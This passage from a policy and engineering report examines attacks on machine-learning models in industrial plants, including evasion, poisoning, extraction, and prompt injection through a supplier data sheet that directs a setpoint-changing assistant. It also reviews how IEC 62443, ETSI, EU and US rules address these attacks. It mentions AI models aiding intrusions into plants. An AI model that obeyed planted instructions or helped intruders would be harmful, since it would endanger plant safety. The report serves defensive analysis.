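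The owner picks a target level for each zone. On this scale, an attacker's skill, money and sophisticated means rise together, but AI has started to give sophisticated means to attackers without specialist skills or much money. With Claude's help, the Monterrey intruder found a route towards a plant without knowing OT, and GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a hardened test network cheaply. An attacker with generic skills, little money and sophisticated means doesn't match any row of the table. An owner who chose level 2 on the assumption that no expert would bother with a small waterworks should probably reconsider that choice.

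Moving up a level doesn't help much against attacks on models, because each higher level requires stronger versions of the same seven kinds of protection.

### Seven requirements against four attacks

IEC 62443 calls these seven kinds of protection its foundational requirements. The table tests each against one attack of each type on the example plant:

- Evasion: a device on the level sensor's wire sends the detector plausible false readings.
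- Poisoning: the device stays there for a month, and the detector retrains on its readings.
- Extraction: an outsider tries to copy the detector, which runs inside the plant, by sending it queries.
- Prompt injection: a supplier's data sheet tells the assistant, which is allowed to change setpoints, to raise the level.

The ratings are this report's own analysis. "Covered" means meeting the requirement in its ordinary sense would stop or expose the attack. "Stretched" means it would do so only if the requirement were interpreted generously, for example if "integrity" included whether a reading is true.

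| Requirement | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication: who or what is connecting | Stretched | Stretched | Covered | Not covered |
| Use control: what each user may do | Not covered | Stretched | Covered | Stretched |
| System integrity: no unauthorised changes | Stretched | Stretched | Not covered | Stretched |
| Data confidentiality: no unauthorised disclosure | Not covered | Not covered | Stretched | Not covered |
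| Restricted data flow: only the necessary links | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Stretched |
| Timely response to events: report violations and correct them | Not covered | Stretched | Covered | Stretched |
| Resource availability: keep working despite denial-of-service attacks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Existing standards cover extraction best because an outside attacker has to connect to a system. Logins, access rights and zone boundaries all make this harder, and repeated failed attempts would show up in the logs.

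The existing requirements cover evasion least well. The sensor is authorised to report a level, the plant needs the link it uses, and the readings trigger no event to respond to. Authentication could help if every sensor signed its signal, but few do. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of its process inputs, which would catch a level of 65 metres. It would take a much broader reading of "content" to require the system to reject a reading of 2.0 metres when the tank is really at 2.7.

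Poisoning has more "stretched" ratings because an owner can treat each retraining as a change to control equipment, which existing rules cover, but the ordinary reading of those rules doesn't require this. For prompt injection, use control and restricted data flow would both become "covered" if the assistant had neither permission nor a route to change a setpoint. In the example, the owner deliberately granted both, so the plant can meet the requirements and still lose the batch.

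Other attack scenarios would change other ratings in the table. If an attacker buys the same detector and measures its power use at home, the attack doesn't involve the plant, and extraction loses all four "covered" ratings. If an outsider tries to edit the stored training data, they face ordinary access control, which would improve the ratings for poisoning. The standard therefore protects a model fairly well against unauthorized access but poorly against false content that arrives by a permitted route.

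Published attempts to apply IEC 62443 to AI run into the same limit, although they don't rate attacks individually. Thermos proposes giving data pipelines, model stores and supplier updates their own trust boundaries within the standard's zones and conduits, but concedes that a platform can satisfy the relevant controls and still give operators misleading recommendations. Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024), in *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, examined machine learning in industrial and nuclear control systems and gradually poisoned a fault detector for a simulated water plant. They paired IEC 62443 with ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, for matters such as data and model management.

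### What the committees are working on

The International Society of Automation (ISA) develops the IEC 62443 standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISA's 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, calls poisoning and prompt injection "genuinely new forms of attack" and says clear standards are lacking. Yet it also presents IEC 62443 as a comprehensive framework for current and future vulnerabilities, which is somewhat inconsistent. The best argument for this claim is that the series is "technology independent", as an IEC decision quoted by ISAGCA describes it. A rule about links between zones, for example, applies to a model server as it does to any other computer. But for the same reason, the series does not cover weaknesses that only learned systems have.

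Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, lists new editions in progress for most of the main parts of IEC 62443, including those for owners, integrators, systems and components. He is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, though the opinions in his slides are his own. The committee also has a temporary group on AI in industrial automation, which his chart appears to show with 22 members, against 185 for the working group that writes IEC 62443. AI does not appear in any of the listed titles. The text may still change, and the committee's approach to the industrial internet of things suggests how. iTeh's *IEC PAS 62443-1-6* (2025) describes a specification on that subject as interim guidance while the committee works new technologies into the main parts.

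Belliardi, a standards official, explains what doesn't carry over from classical security to AI. The existing rules are built around roles, but agents can change roles. Incidents may not be reproducible, and a fix may mean retraining the whole model instead of patching one component. He thinks security standards for AI in manufacturing are more urgent than the corresponding safety standards and further behind, and he describes testing as "still in its infancy".

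Functional safety, the discipline behind safety instrumented systems, has a first document on AI, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes: what existing safety standards can handle, what needs additional methods, and what no known set of methods can make acceptable. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to provide them, but its three parts (requirements, guidance and examples) were still in progress in May 2026. For now, an engineer who wants to replace the tank's 2.8-metre cut-off with a neural network has no finished international standard for judging whether the network is acceptable. An engineer who keeps the second sensor and its simple switch doesn't need one.

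### Documents written for AI

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST report is the usual reference for terminology. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A plant operator can use it to ask a supplier a precise question, such as whether anyone has tested the detector against an attacker who knows the model but controls only three sensors. The report doesn't specify what test result is good enough.

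ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published the closest thing to a list of requirements. Its specification TS 104 223 has 13 principles, 72 detailed items that an organisation can track, and five phases from design to end of life, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. ETSI followed it in December 2025 with a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards bodies reviewed the standard and voted to approve it.

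The standard's content comes close to the model-protection view. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that it covers the whole life cycle and everyone in the supply chain. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard recognises. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from CISA and the UK's NCSC and to a British government code of practice, so its roots are in general computing.

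The standard's stated scope includes systems that contain deep neural networks. It is less clear how far it covers the older statistical detectors, which did best on Blakely's real plant. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. Meeting the standard may therefore be good evidence that a plant owner took care, but, going by that entry, it brings no automatic presumption of compliance with EU law.

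CISA and ASD's ACSC point owners to TS 104 223 and two other ETSI documents, but they also warn that international AI standards are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments". An office can take a suspect model offline while someone investigates, whereas a plant may need to keep a pump running. A standard written for offices would not need to cover how long the process can run without the model.

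Standards bodies know about the gap. *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (Casasa, 2026) finds test benchmarks for AI in manufacturing "largely absent" and no standards for agents in production. It lists ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover testing and attack exercises for generative AI and has a target of 2026. Work on industrial standards is slower. ASTM, another standards organisation, set up a committee on AI in manufacturing only in June 2026, and CESMII's *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems* (2026) reports that the committee has since formed subcommittees and chosen its first priorities. IEEE slides published by NIST (2026) give a target of 2027 to 2028 for a standard on industrial AI data, and 2029 to 2030 for a framework on AI that controls physical equipment in manufacturing, although plants are already installing such systems.

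### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit of these laws. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", security measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. This list closely matches the categories of poisoning, evasion and extraction. Prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a data sheet, also fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, though Article 15 doesn't name it.

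The duty applies only to high-risk systems. An industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws the Act lists.

Many of the models described so far would fall outside both. A paint factory isn't on the list of critical infrastructure, and a model that picks the cheapest temperature within safe limits is hardly a safety component. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component but exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 might therefore not cover a waterworks' learned detector that is used only to spot intruders, even though an intruder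 would want to deceive it.

The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late.

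Two other laws arrive sooner or reach further:

| Law | What it adds for a plant with AI | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazard, and self-evolving ones must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products must assess cyber risks, handle vulnerabilities and report those under active attack | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |

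Of these laws, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to the engineering-limits view, because it limits movement, and such a limit holds whatever the model has learned. It also requires a third party to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. But movement limits leave gaps. When Jia, Poskitt and colleagues' printed patch made a gripper close on a person's hand, the arm was doing its defined task in its defined space. The clause on malicious attempts would have to cover that case, and such an attack is harder to call unforeseeable once researchers have published it.

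The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more equipment, high-risk or not, including most PLCs and the software sold for them. It forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker could use effectively under practical operating conditions. If evasion meets that test, the rule is a problem for any neural network, since CERT/CC described the weakness to altered inputs as a flaw in the algorithm, with no specific fix. The experimental evidence is thinnest on whether evasion does meet it. A supplier could point out that the attackers mostly worked on test rigs, with access that real intruders might not get, while a regulator could answer that altering four sensors out of 82 was enough.

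A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares suppliers a second assessment, but if the first covers only the software around the model, the model itself may go unassessed.

### The US position

The United States has no general federal law comparable to Article 15. Its binding rules apply to individual sectors. The NERC CIP standards for the high-voltage grid, for example, regulate access, configuration changes and suppliers, whether or not a computer runs a model. They therefore probably cover attacks on models much as IEC 62443 does.

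Most advice aimed at AI is voluntary, including the joint guidance from CISA and its partners. NIST is preparing a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and was still refining the preliminary draft in working sessions in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). It has also planned a roadmap for responding to AI incidents and set up a workshop for it, partly to find gaps in current guidance. A US plant can have good security and break no rule while its detector trains on anything the sensors send. The same is true of many European plants, at least until the end of 2027.

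### Rules, tests and who is responsible

Hoffman's survey found that no single company documents whether a combined AI system can send commands to a plant. For the heater in the example plant, control and knowledge might be divided like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | The model and its training | Whether the model's output reaches a controller, and how fast the heater can safely change |
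| Cloud host | Computers, logins and connections | What a normal setpoint looks like |
| Automation vendor | The controller, the link and any limits in them | Why the model asked for a value |
| Plant owner | The process, the contracts and the decision to connect them | What data trained the model, and what the supplier changed last week |

If a manipulated model holds the heater at 79 °C for months, each company can still show that its own part worked. The model's output is within its permitted range, the host delivers an authenticated message, and the temperature stays below the controller's limit of 80 °C.

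EU law deals with some of this. For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes one company, the provider, responsible for compliance. The provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A plant owner who develops a model and uses it under the plant's own name can become the provider. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a cloud service if the product's maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform a function. The Act generally does not cover a cloud service that the owner rents separately.

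Elsewhere, owners have to rely on the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to demand details of every AI feature, the right to switch features off, and a warning when the supplier learns that its AI can give improper advice. Unlike ordinary vulnerability notices, this warning would cover bad behaviour without a software bug. The agencies also want cloud contracts to specify who handles AI security, incidents and audits. Owners can ask for all of this at the next renewal, so unclear responsibility is probably the easiest of the three gaps to close. However, a small waterworks may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier.

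The United States lacks rules, as does Europe for ordinary factory models, but the lack of test methods matters most because new rules would achieve little without them. A contract that only requires the detector to resist evasion is too vague, as Erba and colleagues' results on the WADI rig show. When an attacker who controlled one PLC's sensors replayed old readings, the detector's recall barely fell, so a supplier who tested only that attack could report a pass. When the attacker instead searched for better values for the same sensors, the detector missed most of the attack data. A usable test would have to specify what the attacker knows and controls, how many false alarms are acceptable and what result counts as a pass. Given Blakely's comparison, it should also require data from the buyer's own plant.

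A limit is much easier to test. With the heater disconnected, the owner can request 81 °C from the setpoint program and check whether the controller receives it. Until tests for models exist, a contract that specifies such limits will be easier to enforce than one that promises a robust model.
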